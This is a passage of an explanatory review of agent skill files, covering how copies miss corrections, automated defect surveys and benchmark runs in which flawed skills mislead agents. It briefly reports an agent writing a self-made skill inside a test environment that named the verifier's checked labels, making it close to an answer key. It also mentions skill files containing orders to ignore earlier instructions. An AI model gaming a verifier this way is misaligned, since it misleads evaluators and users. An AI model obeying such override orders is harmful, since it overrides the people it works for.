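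This check is rough, because a copy that missed a very small edit could still count as a match, and one that caught up later could count as diverged. The agreement is still useful because Seddik's study is weakest in how it identifies sources. Gao and colleagues linked copies to sources in a different way and left out the catalogues that dominate the larger dataset, but found nearly the same share.

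Corrections seem to reach copied program code more often than copied skills. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (He, Mockus and colleagues, 2026) traced 17,314 commits that copied files with a known security flaw. In 47% of cases, the exact corrected file later appeared in the project that had made the copy. In 84%, someone at least replaced the flawed version with an edited one, though the edit may not have fixed the flaw. The researchers treat the two figures as the ends of a range, which Seddik compares with the 20.9% for skills.

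The code and skill figures are hard to compare directly. The code figures are for security flaws, which usually come with a public warning, while the skill figure covers every kind of edit, including new examples and better wording that an adopter may not need. Adopters of code also had much longer to update their copies. Where He and colleagues could date the repair, half of the projects took more than 640 days to make it, while skills had existed for only about ten months. Fewer than half of those repairs would have been in place after ten months, which would bring even the upper code figure below 42%. The difference in age may therefore explain a good part of the gap between code and skills.

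Time alone does not guarantee a repair, though. He and colleagues describe a flaw in the compression library zlib that stayed in a copy inside another project, PointCloudLibrary, for almost nine years after its discovery. The copy had no version number or record of its origin that a scanner could have matched to the warning. In their wider sample of copied files, only 4.3% had a usable record of their origin and 2.0% a record of their version. Skills usually lack such records too, so waiting longer may not help much unless their owners know where to look.

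### A correction and its hundred copies

Suppose 100 repositories have copied bank-csv-import directly from its author, who then replaces the day-first rule with a step that checks which date format the bank uses. If this correction is copied as often as other edits, about 21 of the repositories will get it and the other 79 will keep the mistake.

Corrections are less likely to reach copies of copies. If 50 of the repositories had copied from the author and the other 50 from those copies, the correction would need two steps to reach the second group. The chance of it reaching any one repository in that group is 0.209 × 0.209, or about 4%, if each step is independent and nobody goes back to the author's version. Only about 13 of the 100 copies would then have the new rule.

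Corrections may spread differently from other edits, and none of these studies measured them separately. A user who gets wrong totals has a good reason to look for a newer version. But the corrected file may differ from the faulty one by a single line, and the author has no list of adopters to notify. An adopter who has rewritten half of the skill may not want to replace it with the author's version, and would then have to find the changed line and copy it by hand.

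Copies that don't update also keep out later mistakes. If the author's original rule had been correct and a later edit had introduced the mistake, the same 79 repositories would not have received it. Seddik nevertheless recommends that platforms distribute versioned references to skills instead of copies.

The number of faulty copies also differs from the number of people who get wrong results. The histories show that a file is in a repository, but not whether an agent ever loaded it. Someone who copied a catalogue of 300 skills may use five. Some of the 79 repositories with the old date rule may belong to people who never upload a bank statement, and others to people in Britain, for whom the rule works. But skills that users install only on their own computers do not appear in public repositories, so there may be many more copies than these studies can count.

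### Which repositories to review first

If corrections reach so few copies, it makes sense to find a skill's faults before other people copy it. Seddik tested how much a limited number of reviews could achieve for skills that give an agent risky capabilities. A skill was flagged if it included executable files, approved tools in advance or told the agent to do something risky.

The test used the history before 1 April 2026 to choose 100 repositories and the following months to measure the effect. It assumed that reviewing a repository removes every flagged skill in it and all later copies descended from those skills. Reviewing the 100 repositories that the model ranked as the most likely sources would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of flagged skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most stars. The model's ranking also would have prevented more adoptions than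 the star ranking when Seddik moved the dividing date to 1 March or 1 May.

Preventing 14.9% of the adoptions is a large improvement on 0.5%, but the other 85.1% still happen. Better predictions would not have helped very much. Even a list drawn up in hindsight prevented only about a quarter, because roughly half of the later adoptions were of skills that did not exist when the reviews took place. Reviewers would have to repeat the reviews regularly. They would have some time to catch a new skill, since it usually takes weeks to reach most of its adopters.

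The flags don't measure whether a skill is correct, since they would catch a skill with a sound, useful script and miss a page of wrong advice with no commands in it. The bank skill would probably be flagged because of its script rather than its date rule. The ranking of repositories is more widely useful because it depends on how people copy skills, not on what is wrong with them. A reviewer looking for honest mistakes could start with the same 100 repositories.

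The benefit could be smaller for faulty skills because they are harder to detect. A program can search for executable files, but the day-first rule looks reasonable until someone tries it on an American statement. If reviewers caught four in ten faulty skills, and faulty skills were distributed across repositories like the flagged ones, the same 100 reviews would prevent about 6% of later adoptions.

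Faulty skills may well spread differently from flagged ones. Flagged skills reached 28.6% of repositories, compared with the 41.1% expected if the flags were placed at random. Some adopters may avoid skills that can run commands, since they can see when a skill comes with a script, or the most copied catalogues may contain fewer such skills. A fault such as a wrong date format has no such visible sign, so faulty skills may not spread less than sound ones.

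## Surveys of published skill files: how common defects are and which can be seen

Researchers have run automatic checks on large collections of skill files to estimate how many are defective, since repository histories show only how skills spread. The checks find problems in nearly every file, but most of the problems are minor untidiness, and none of the checks can determine whether an instruction is true.

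### Thirty-one checks on 138,133 files

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest of these surveys. They collected SKILL.md files from GitHub and the registry agentskills.in and removed exact duplicates, which left 138,133 files from 20,556 repositories. They did not filter by popularity or age, so the sample may include skills that nobody uses any more. One repository supplied 17,284 of the files, about an eighth of the total, so the way its files are written affects all the percentages.

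The researchers then wrote 31 checks, each a small program that searches for a text pattern or measures something such as length. Fourteen are based on the format's specification and the documentation for Claude Code, and the other 17 on research in security and software engineering.

| Category (number of checks) | What the checks look for | Share of files with a typical defect |
|---|---|---|
| Routing metadata (6) | Missing, vague or overlong descriptions | 52.3% don't say when to use the skill |
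| Body content (5) | Long or padded instructions | 44.3% repeat the skill's name as a heading |
| Resource organisation (3) | Code and examples that belong in separate files | 32.1% have too many examples in the body |
| Prohibited content (4) | Installation notes, changelogs, licence text, unfinished passages | 16.8% have at least one of these |
| Behavioural safety (6) | Passwords, unguarded deletion, skipped safety checks | 5.8% have credentials, a user's file paths or a command that skips checks |
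| Portability (4) | Models, paths and commands tied to one system | 5.8% have at least one of these |
| Persona and scope (3) | Orders to take on a new role or ignore earlier instructions | 6.8% have at least one of these |

At least one check flagged 91.8% of the files, and the average file had 2.5 defects. Zhang and colleagues warn against concluding that 92% of skills are broken, because the figure counts a repeated heading the same as a published password. They also report that 89.3% of files violate the official specification, but some of their rules are stricter than the specification. For example, their guideline for descriptions is 250 characters, while the specification allows 1,024.

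The researchers tested each check on two files they had written, one with the defect and one without, and every check flagged only the defective file. When they raised and lowered the numerical limits on a sample of 10,000 skills, the share with a defect stayed between 88.8% and 94.6%. These tests show that the programs work as intended and that the total doesn't depend on exact limits, but not how often a check is wrong about a real file. The researchers did not review the safety matches by hand. A skill for security audits may quote a malicious prompt to explain it, and a pattern will match the quoted prompt just as it would a real one. The scanner of the registry ClawHub has the same problem. Of 108 appeals against its warnings, 63 concerned patterns for passwords or keys in legitimate security skills.

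Files explicitly marked as AI-generated averaged 3.23 defects, compared with 2.34 for the rest, and safety defects were 2.3 times as common in them. This is weak evidence that models write worse skills than people do, because the unmarked group also contains many generated files, and people who leave the mark in may be less careful in general.

The skill bank-csv-import would probably pass all 31 checks. Its description includes when to use it, its body is four lines long, and it has no passwords or personal file paths. It would then be counted among the 8.2% of files with no defects, even though it puts American transactions in the wrong month.

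### Defects that matter when a skill changes hands

Some defects do little harm while only the author uses a skill. An author can call a badly described skill by name, but a stranger's agent has to choose it from its description. Zhang and colleagues tested how defects in descriptions affect retrieval, using a keyword search over the descriptions of 20,000 skills. When the query came from a skill's metadata, the search ranked the right skill first in 88.5% of cases if its description had no defects, and in 82.6% if it had some. With queries made from names and folder paths, the figures were 26.7% and 24.3%. These differences are small, and they may change when a language model chooses the skill, as it does in most harnesses. Improving a faulty skill's description can also increase the harm it does, because more agents will load it.

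A skill may also depend on the author's computer. The command `pbcopy`, which copies text to the clipboard, exists on a Mac but not on Windows, and a path to the author's home folder works only on that computer. Portability defects of this kind appeared in 12.8% of the AI-marked files and 4.6% of the others. Even a standard field can behave differently in different agent software. Li et al. (2026) point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that Claude Code applies the `allowed-tools` field, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, does not read it. The same skill may therefore run with different tools from those the author listed.

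None of the 31 checks looks for missing files, although a program could easily compare the file names in the instructions with the contents of the folder. Such a check would have caught the seven missing files in the January listing of dependency-upgrade. If someone copied only the SKILL.md of the bank skill, the agent would have neither the cleaning script nor the notes on unusual column names.

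Overlong skill files are a bigger problem for a user with many skills than for an author testing one. The specification recommends at most 500 lines, and 10.4% of the files were longer. Zhang and colleagues collected one GitHub complaint that 28 skills, totaling 34,000 tokens, made start-up take more than four minutes.

### Smells in the skills of popular projects

A "code smell" is a feature of a program that often accompanies deeper problems. *From Anatomy to Smells* (Hong, Imani and Ahmed, 2026) applies the idea to skills and defines a smell as any departure from recommended practice in writing a SKILL.md file.

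The researchers started with a dump of 133,149 skills from skills.sh. They kept English skills with at least ten downloads a week, then those in the top tenth by repository stars, which meant at least 8,000 stars. After removing skills with duplicate names, they picked one at random from each repository. This left 241 skills, of which they could retrieve 238. The sample represents well-known projects, so the typical public skill may be worse.

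To compile the list of recommended practices, they searched Google for advice on writing skills and kept 29 of the top 50 results, including vendor documentation and blog posts. Where sources disagreed, they followed the majority. They then reversed each of the 26 resulting practices to define a smell, so the advice to include a validation step became the smell "No Validation Step". Simple scripts detect five of the smells, and a language model looks for the other 21.

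Only one of the 238 files had no smells, and the average was 10.5. The most common smell, found in 94% of files, was having no text to discourage the agent from skipping required steps. 78% of files sent the agent into complex work without a planning or checking stage, and 69% had no validation step. Twenty of the 26 smells are omissions like these, so a short skill for a simple job can have several of them without being hard to use.

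The rates for individual smells are rough. The researchers labelled 53 of the files by hand, and the detector's F1 score on them, which accounts for both missed smells and false alarms, was 0.78 out of 1. But some of the detector's rates for the full sample are far from the hand-labelled ones. By the researchers' labels, 57% of the 53 files lacked an output template, while the detector flagged this in 25% of all 238. For warnings that the author had failed to highlight, the figures were 57% and 81%.

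To see whether authors remove smells, Hong and colleagues ran the detector on every version of the 142 files that had changed at least once, over 35 weeks ending in June 2026. They found no sign that any smell became less common, and concluded that smells tend to get worse over time. The second claim is less certain because about half of the skills did not exist in the first 18 weeks, so new files could account for part of any increase. In the last seven weeks, when all 142 files were present, the rates stayed flat. Seven weeks is a short time to wait for corrections, but the files' individual histories also showed few corrections.

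The bank skill would do much worse here than on the 31 checks, because it has no validation step and no instruction for the agent to ask the user anything. The second smell is close to the real fault, since a question about the date format would have prevented the error. But 77% of the sampled skills have the same smell, so it would not lead a reviewer to the date rule.

### Four kinds of error, and what it takes to find them

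Errors in skills differ in how much a reader can find out from the file alone.

| Kind of error | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken link or missing field | A reference to a file that is not in the folder | Reading the file and listing the folder |
| Wrong command or name | `npx react-codeshift` | Looking up the name in a package registry |
| False claim or wrong formula | A total that leaves out one column | Knowing the subject or redoing the calculation |
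| Procedure that fails on some tasks | The day-first date rule | Trying it on a task where it fails |

Programs can handle most of the first two kinds. They can check commands that call a skill's own scripts without looking outside the skill's folder. A prompt in *SkillScriptBench* (2026), a test of how well agents maintain skills with scripts, has a language model compare each command in SKILL.md with the script it calls. The model looks for misspelled options, missing arguments and wrong paths, and must quote the script as evidence. According to the prompt, the program "validates references, not behavioral correctness", so a command can match its script even if the script does the wrong thing.

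An excerpt in the smells study shows why formulas are harder to check with patterns. It comes from a spreadsheet skill and adds a budget row with 3,000, 3,000, 3,500 and 3,500 in columns B to E. Column F adds them up with `SUM(B:E)`, in simplified form, which gives 13,000. The formula is correct, but the study lists the passage as a smell because it prescribes an exact series of commands. With `SUM(B:D)`, the total would be wrong, at 9,500, and the passage would have the same smell. Both formulas are valid, so a general pattern can't identify the wrong one. A programmer could write a pattern for this particular mistake, but only after someone had found it.

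A language model might well notice the missing column if someone asked it to check the skill's arithmetic. But none of the 26 smells concerns whether a statement is true, and neither do the ten criteria that a language model applies in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (Kevin, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA study. Those criteria cover matters such as clear instructions, good examples and a professional tone. In specialised fields, checking the facts also requires an expert. The maintainers of *Scientific Agent Skills* usually start with a draft from a language model, review it by hand and test the basic functions where they can. They describe these steps as "authoring and maintenance, not domain validation".

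Even an expert reader may not spot the defect in a procedure that fails only on some tasks. The rule "Read every date as day/month/year" is wrong only for certain files, and the reader doesn't have those files. The same is true of the rollback script in dependency-upgrade.

### Instructions that used to be right

No published survey appears to have checked whether the instructions in a large sample of public skills are accurate. The closest is a much smaller study of outdated skills, *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which compared 49 real software skills with the current state of the packages, websites and services they mention. Before running their detection program, the researchers recorded which skills were out of date, and found at least one outdated detail in 22 (45%).

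The program, SkillGuard, first collects details that may change, such as web addresses, version numbers and command options. A language model then decides which of them the skill relies on. For example, a skill relies on a version number in an installation command but not on one in a comment. SkillGuard checks only the details the skill relies on against public sources such as package registries. In a separate test, a simpler program that checked every detail raised false alarms in 40% of cases.

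SkillGuard flagged 14 of the 49 skills, including 12 of the 22 known to be out of date. It missed the other 10. A second review confirmed that the remaining two flags, which had looked like false alarms, were also correct. One skill had a dead link to MLflow, a tool for tracking machine-learning experiments, and the other used the old address of a page for the data tool dbt. Counting these two would raise the number of out-of-date skills to 24.

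The 45% is not a failure rate, because it includes cases like the moved page. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that an old address may do no harm if it redirects to the new one. In another trial in the same paper, also with 49 skills, they counted only 11 as out of date. The share therefore seems to depend heavily on what counts as out of date, and 49 software skills can't represent all the others. But the study does show that staleness is easy to miss in the text. Hong and colleagues found their "time-sensitive content" smell in only 3% of files, because it covers passages that depend on the current date, not ordinary commands that have stopped working.

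Many authors never fix defects in the skills they publish. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that most of the software-engineering skills it studied on ClawHub had no update after their first release, and that 969 had only one version. A skill with many versions is not necessarily better maintained, since some authors released the same content repeatedly.

Agents could update the skills, but they also make mistakes. In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave six models the skills for a software project and the full list of code changes in its next release. The models had to revise whatever was now wrong and leave the rest alone. The researchers chose 105 releases that had made skills outdated, with a median of 92 stale lines, so the study cannot show how common staleness is. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had an F1 score of 69.7%, a measure that combines the share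 of stale lines it changed with the share of its changes that fell on stale lines. GPT-5.4 changed more of the stale lines (74.6%), but over 40% of the lines it changed were not listed as stale. MiniMax-M2.5 was more cautious and left more than three quarters of the stale lines unchanged. Newer models may do better.

The models in this test also knew that a release had changed something, which an agent in normal use may not.

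### Whether tidy files work better

Hong and colleagues call the effect of smells on an agent's performance an open question. Nobody seems to have tested whether their 26 smells predict failed tasks, but Kevin and colleagues ran a similar test with other measures of tidiness. They scored 145 skills with about fifty fixed rules and, separately, with the language model's ten criteria. For 62 of these skills, they could compare the scores with how much better agents did on the same tasks with the skill than without it.

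Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. This correlation between a skill's benefit and its score was −0.02 for the fixed rules and −0.03 for the language model. The two scores hardly agreed with each other either, with a correlation of 0.14 across all 145 skills.

With only 62 skills, the result can't rule out a weak relationship. The 95% interval for the fixed rules runs from −0.27 to 0.23. Most of the 145 skills also had similar scores, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Badly written files might prove to perform worse in a collection that had more of them. But among ordinary skills that pass a basic review, the score seems to help little in picking the useful ones.

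The low scores can be misleading. Under the fixed rules, 97.2% of the skills lost points for not naming an author and 97.9% for having no section on limitations, though the standard format requires neither. A limitations section would help someone about to rely on the skill, but leaving it out doesn't make the other instructions wrong.

The same study found a fault in a tidy skill, OpenClaw's agent-transcript, which is meant to remove private information from records of agent sessions. The skill passed all 11 checks and scored 89 out of 100, although the review skipped the security scan and did not cover the script that produces the output. In a single run, the researchers planted a fake access key in a record. The script left the key in an intermediate file, and the agent removed it only from the final file.

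Useful skills can also look poorly written. *SkillGenBench* (2026) compares programs that generate skills. The program whose skills did best on coding and document tasks scored lower than others for preserving strict rules and describing procedures.

*SkillCT* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. It rated 4,098 public skills on nine qualities and reports that revising skills to raise their scores also raised the success rate on tasks. However, only three of the nine qualities concern the text alone. Four depend on how models respond to the skill, such as whether they turn down requests outside its scope, and two depend on human judgement. Revising a skill to improve those six may change what it tells the agent to do, so the gain could come mainly from better instructions rather than tidier text.

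## Controlled runs: what a flawed skill does to the agent that loads it

Researchers measure a skill's effect by comparing runs with and without it, much as the Agent Skills guide advises skill authors to do. They keep the task, model, harness, input files and verifier the same. For bank-csv-import, the task might be to total an American bank statement by month. Without the skill, the agent may see a date like 03/25/2026 and work out that the month comes first. If its totals are right without the skill and wrong with it, the skill's day-first rule is the likely cause.

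When an agent misreads a date after loading a flawed skill, the skill is only the likely cause. A model can do the same task differently each time, and an agent without the skill may also misread dates now and then. Researchers therefore need many runs to tell the effect of a skill from ordinary variation. They also have to read the records of individual runs to see which instructions the agent followed.

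### Carefully chosen skills help on average

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, compared such runs on 84 tasks in 11 fields, including healthcare, manufacturing and finance. They tested seven combinations of model and harness and graded the results with test scripts. Skills that the researchers had reviewed raised the average pass rate from 24.3% to 40.6%. In a later version with 87 tasks and 18 combinations, the rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved. Most of the tasks stayed the same, so the later result is not fully independent. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026), which used the benchmark to test a method for improving skills, counts 79 tasks shared by the set of 87 and an earlier set of 86.

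Some of the gains were large. One task was to use US streamflow data to find river stations at risk of flooding. Without a skill, agents tried simple thresholds or unsuitable statistics, and 1.9% of runs passed. With a skill that included the statistical distribution the US Geological Survey uses for floods and the functions for fitting it, 68.5% passed.

A typical public skill would probably help less than the ones tested. Reviewers rejected tasks that agents could solve without guidance and required the skills to be error-free. The chosen skills averaged 10.1 out of 12 on the researchers' quality scale, compared with 6.2 for public skills in general. Li and colleagues call their setting an optimistic scenario.

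*SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026), by Han, Zhang and colleagues, covers only software work and found much smaller gains. It pairs 49 public skills with 565 tasks in real projects. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, passed 89.8% of the tasks without the skills and 91.0% with them. The pass rate did not change for 39 of the skills. In a later version with 98 skills and four configurations, the pass rate rose only from 76.6% to 76.9%, and 92 of the skills had no detectable effect.

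A good explanation for this in the first version is that the agent had little room to improve. For 24 of the 49 skills, it passed every task with or without the skill. Models also already have a lot of programming knowledge. In the first version of SkillsBench, software engineering gained only 4.5 percentage points, the least of the 11 fields. A poor match between skills and tasks is unlikely to be the cause, since the model that wrote the tasks was given the text of the skill.

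### Most of the recorded harm is a few runs

Skills raised the average pass rate in SkillsBench but lowered it on some tasks. In the first version, 16 of the 84 tasks had a lower pass rate with the skills than without. The largest drop, 39.3 points on a task called taxonomy-tree-merge, is too large to attribute to chance. In the later version, the pass rate fell on 13 of 87 tasks.

Many of the other drops are small. Li and colleagues describe nine from the later version, ranging from 1.9 to 7.4 points. Each task had 54 runs with the skills and 54 without (18 combinations, three runs each), so these drops are differences of one to four runs. If about half the runs of a task normally pass, two sets of 54 can easily differ by four passes even when the skill has no effect.

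The researchers read the records for these tasks and give plausible reasons for the drops. On adaptive-cruise-control, for example, they say the skill led agents to use a heavier optimisation method when a simpler one would have worked. This may well have happened in some runs, but a difference of three runs out of 54 is weak evidence for such a detailed explanation.

The evidence of harm in the first version of SWE-Skills-Bench is even weaker. Han and colleagues report that three skills lowered the pass rate by 9 to 10 points. The agent did only 10 or 11 tasks for each of these skills, once with the skill and once without, so each drop amounts to one task. The same caution applies to the benefits, because five of the seven skills that raised the pass rate did so by one task.

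Single runs can be misleading. Suppose an agent passes a certain kind of task 90% of the time, with or without a skill. If it runs once with the skill and once without, the chance that only the run with the skill fails is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%. In 100 such pairs, about nine would make the skill look harmful and another nine would make it look helpful.

### Skills made from failed attempts

The skills in these comparisons were mostly good. In *Demystifying Agent Skills*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of the experience behind a skill. They collected successful and failed runs of each task and had a model condense five of them into a SKILL.md file. They then measured how often agents passed with skills made from different mixtures of successes and failures, giving the agents five attempts at each task.

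| Agent and benchmark | No skill | Skill from 5 successes | Skill from 1 success, 4 failures | Skill from 5 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, Terminal-Bench 2 | 59.4% | 75.5% | 71.0% | 51.6% |
| Codex, SkillsBench | 50.8% | 72.5% | 61.7% | 45.0% |
| Codex, Terminal-Bench Pro | 53.9% | 74.6% | 58.2% | 43.0% |
| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench 2 | 50.0% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 47.7% |
| Gemini CLI, SkillsBench | 47.6% | 74.3% | 60.0% | 41.0% |
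| Gemini CLI, Terminal-Bench Pro | 56.2% | 66.9% | 56.9% | 46.2% |

Skills made only from failed runs lowered the agent's score below its no-skill baseline in all six comparisons, by 2.3 to 10.9 points. The smallest drops could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for all six. Including one successful run among the five raised the score above the baseline every time, though only barely in the last row.

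In the study's standard setup, the model that wrote the skill had information on which runs had failed, so it could at least turn them into warnings. An ordinary user who saves a method after a wrong result may not know the result was wrong. In that case, the agent would record the failed procedure as a successful one, and the skill might do more damage than those in the last column.

Jiang and colleagues also looked at how skills changed what agents did. In a sample of 238 labelled runs, they attributed 65.7% of the skill cases to "procedural anchoring", meaning that the skill kept the agent to a more reliable series of steps. The skill supplied a missing fact in only 4.5% of cases. If agents rely on skills mainly for what to do next, a wrong step is likely to matter more than a wrong background fact.

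### When the agent writes its own skill

SkillsBench also tested skills that models wrote for themselves. In the first version, where an agent wrote down useful procedures before starting the task, the average pass rate was 1.3 points lower than with no skill. In the later version, one session wrote the skill and a fresh session did the task. The pass rate fell by 8.1 points for Claude Code, 11.3 for Codex and 11.5 for Gemini CLI.

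Judging from the run records, bad advice in the generated skills appears to be only part of the reason. In 10 of 12 Codex and Gemini CLI runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never opened or mentioned the generated skill, so its contents could not have affected those runs. In some Claude Code runs, writing the skill used up effort meant for the task. On threejs-to-obj, a 3D conversion task, the agent produced a correct file while preparing the skill, but the run ended before the agent delivered a result.

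One of the best results for a generated skill was misleading. On fix-visual-stability, a task about repairing a web app, the agent passed with the skill it had written and failed with the reviewed one. It had written its skill inside the test environment, so the instructions named that app's faulty components and the labels the verifier would check for, which made the skill close to an answer key. If its author published it because it passed that test, someone with a different app would get instructions about components that their app doesn't have.

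### 125 failures and the skills behind them

Average pass rates can't show which part of a skill went wrong. Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, looked for failures they could trace to a particular skill. They took the tasks from SkillsBench and SWE-Skills-Bench and searched two public registries for skills similar to the benchmarks' own, which gave them up to six skills per task. They ran the tasks with one harness, OpenCode, and one model, Claude Opus 4.6.

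A failed run became a candidate if another run passed the same task without a skill or with a different one, which showed that the model could do the task. The researchers then removed duplicates, cases with too little evidence and cases where the verifier was probably at fault, leaving 125 of the 315 candidates. They read the records of these runs and agreed on a cause for each failure.

| What went wrong | Failures |
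|---|---|
| The agent did a required part of the task incorrectly | 46 |
| The agent left out a required part | 36 |
| The agent saved or connected its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| The agent used a broken or different software setup | 13 |
| The prescribed steps took too long to finish | 4 |
| The skill's description misled the agent about when to use it | 2 |

One of the omissions shows how a useful example can cause a failure. The task was to build a demonstration program that finds passages in documents and uses them to answer questions. The instructions required adjustable settings for passage length, overlap, the number of passages to retrieve and the language model. An example in the skill had settings for the passages but none for the model. The agent's program had the same settings as the example, so it failed the test that required a way to change the model. In the passing run,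 the agent included a field for the model's name.

The example was accurate but incomplete for this task, and the agent had the full list of requirements in the task itself. Dong and colleagues found that in many of the cases, as in this one, the agent treated defaults, templates and examples from the skill as if they were requirements of the task. A reviewer who checked that every statement in such a skill was true would therefore miss the problem.

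Only two of the failures came from a skill that gave the wrong signal about when it applied. The researchers had kept only skills with descriptions similar to the original ones, so this doesn't show that unrelated skills are harmless. The agent could also ignore a skill that didn't seem to fit. Jiang and colleagues tested the choice of skills more directly, by giving agents a collection that grew from 5 to 100 skills. As it grew, the intended skills fell from 29.6% to 3.3% of those the agents used, but success on the tasks stayed stable. Agents apparently used related skills instead, or did the work with little help from any skill.

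### How many of the failures the skills caused

The 125 cases cannot show how often skills cause failures, because the researchers chose cases in which a skill did harm. Up to 3,444 comparisons between a skill and no skill were possible, but the paper doesn't report how many were run, or how many runs passed with a skill and failed without one. Both numbers are needed to compare the harm with the benefit.

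The passing run had no skill in 38 of the 125 cases and a different skill in the other 87. When a failure appeared in both kinds of comparison, Dong and colleagues counted it among the 38, so the agent probably failed most of the 87 tasks without a skill as well. In those cases, the skill may have been no worse than having none, and the passing run may just have had a better one.

Each pass or fail also comes from a single run, so results with and without a skill can differ by chance, and testing several skills per task makes such mismatches more common. If an agent passes a task 90% of the time regardless of skill, the chance that it passes without a skill and fails with at least one of six is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9^6), or about 42%. Real tasks are often more stable than this, and a task that the agent always passes or always fails would produce no mismatches. But a search for mismatched runs will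 still pick up some that the skills didn't cause.

Reading the records reduces this problem. In the demonstration program, the setting the agent left out was also missing from the skill's example, which is much better evidence that the skill caused the failure than the failed test alone. But an agent without the skill might sometimes omit the same setting. The researchers could have checked this by running the task several more times with and without the skill, and again with the missing setting added to the example.

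The researchers also built a tool, SkillTriage, in which the model GPT-5.5 compares the two runs and identifies the cause of the failure. It gave the same detailed cause as the researchers in 111 of the 125 failures. But the tool needs both a failed run and a successful one, and people must have already confirmed that the skill caused the failure. A user who gets a wrong result usually has only the failed run, and may not know that it failed.

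### Wrong content and wrong use

The 125 cases are categorized by what went wrong in the result, which can look the same whether the skill was faulty or misapplied. In one spreadsheet task, the agent had to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP. With exports of 300, imports of 250 and a GDP of 1,000, the answer is 5, but the agent's formula would have given 0.05 because it left out the multiplication by 100. The skill might have contained a wrong formula, or one that is correct for tasks that ask for a ratio. The paper's account does not quote the part of the skill that led to the mistake.

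SWE-Skills-Bench has a clearer example of misuse. The task was to write security settings for a service that used the gRPC protocol and was managed by Linkerd, a program that handles traffic between parts of a larger system. The linkerd-patterns skill had a template for almost the same settings, but for the HTTP/1 protocol and in an older version of the settings format. The agent copied the protocol and the version from the template. Without the skill, it chose the right protocol and a newer version.

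The agent with the skill also invented a field that exists in no version of Linkerd and added a network rule that nobody had asked for. Han and colleagues blame the template for these mistakes too, because it mixes several kinds of access rules. That explanation is less certain here than for the copied values, which appear word for word in the skill. The invented field doesn't appear there, and models sometimes invent fields without any skill.

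They recommend that skill authors prefer general guidance to templates with fixed values. This would have helped with Linkerd, but it conflicts with some of the evidence from SkillsBench. In the ten tasks with the largest gains, Li and colleagues found that good skills often included a ready-made script with suitable default values, or the exact file format that the verifier expected. Specific details help an agent if they match the task but otherwise mislead it, so skill authors may do better to keep the details and say which values the agent has to check, such as the protocol in the template or the date format in bank-csv-import.

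### What a verifier counts as a failure

Benchmark verifiers can catch mistakes that a user would miss. Someone who tries the demonstration program might get good answers for weeks before wanting to change the model. A bank customer may never compare the monthly totals with the original statement. Either user would consider the task a success and might recommend the skill to others.

Verifiers can also be stricter than users. Work saved in the wrong place accounts for 24 of the 125 failures. In one case, the agent wrote plausible program files but did not put them in the folder the task specified. A developer might move them in a few seconds, but an automated system that expects files in a certain folder would also fail to find them.

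An agent's own checks may not match the verifier's either. In a task involving openpyxl, a Python library for spreadsheets, the agent decided the project's version was too old and installed a newer one. It tested its work with the newer version, but the verifier used the project's copy. In the passing run, the agent repaired the old copy instead. Testing in the wrong environment can therefore give an agent the same kind of false positive that an author gets from testing bank-csv-import only on British statements.

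### Correct results at twice the cost

Dong and colleagues also found 182 cases in which both runs passed but the one with the skill under study used more time and more tokens than the other, and at least twice as much of one of the two. These cases have the same limits as the failures, since they come from one model and one harness and the researchers selected them for their high use of time and tokens.

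Unnecessary work was the main cause in 114 cases, including 67 in which the agent tested, rebuilt or debugged far more than it needed to. In another 46, the extra text made each call to the model more expensive, and in 43 of those the text was in the skill's body rather than its supporting files. The remaining 22 involved installing or repairing software that the skill had led the agent to use.

Authors should therefore be careful with the common advice to include a validation step. A skill that tells the agent to run every test after every small change can double the cost without changing the result. A short check for a known risk is probably a better use of the agent's time.

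Token use also varies between runs, so comparing one run with a skill to one run without it can exaggerate the skill's effect. In the first version of SWE-Skills-Bench, the agent used 451% more tokens with a skill called service-mesh-observability and 78% fewer with one called python-resilience. It passed every task for both skills, with or without the skill loaded. A user who sees only correct results has little reason to suspect that a skill is wasting money, and its author is unlikely to hear about it.

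### Whether agents notice a mistake

SkillsBench has one example of an agent trusting a skill that was probably wrong. In the 3d-scan-calc task, the agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. A skill written by a model stated, as a "critical gotcha", that the coordinates were in millimetres, and it included a script to convert them. In both runs that Li and colleagues describe, the agent ran the script without questioning the unit, and the mass was wrong by a factor of about 1,000, although every other step was correct. The reviewed skill for the same task warned against assuming millimetres.

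Ten days after these runs, the benchmark's maintainers changed the verifier to accept the millimetre reading as well. The example is therefore better evidence that agents follow a skill's assumptions than that this assumption was wrong. If the task left the unit open, an agent could reasonably have followed the skill, but stating the assumption in the answer would have been safer because the user could then have checked it.

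Checks written into a skill can also be wrong. For a task on measuring vital signs with radar, a model wrote a skill that included limits for plausible results, but they were too loose to flag the script's own implausible output. The reviewed skill had a cross-check that the generated one lacked.

These examples do not show how often agents notice mistakes in a skill, because an agent that corrects a wrong unit will probably pass the task, and its run will then be missing from a collection of failures. To measure this, researchers would have to plant a known mistake in a sound skill and count the runs in which the agent follows it, corrects it or warns the user. They would also need runs with the original skill to see how often the agent makes the same mistake without being told to.

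The result would depend on what the agent can see. An agent using bank-csv-import would have reason to doubt the skill's day-first rule if an American statement included 03/25/2026, because there is no 25th month. If every transaction fell within the first 12 days of a month, the dates alone would not reveal the mistake. A fair test would include both kinds of statement, since a careful agent could catch the mistake in the first but might have to ask the user about the second.

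The agent's situation also matters. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) points out that nearly all the evidence on how much skills help comes from agents that start with no memory and a skill someone has picked for the task. The benchmark is designed to compare these agents with ones that choose from an installed library and remember earlier work. An agent that remembers an American customer's last statement might question the date rule, while one that remembers only British statements might be even more likely to trust it.

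## Transfer tests: whether a skill that works for one model works for another

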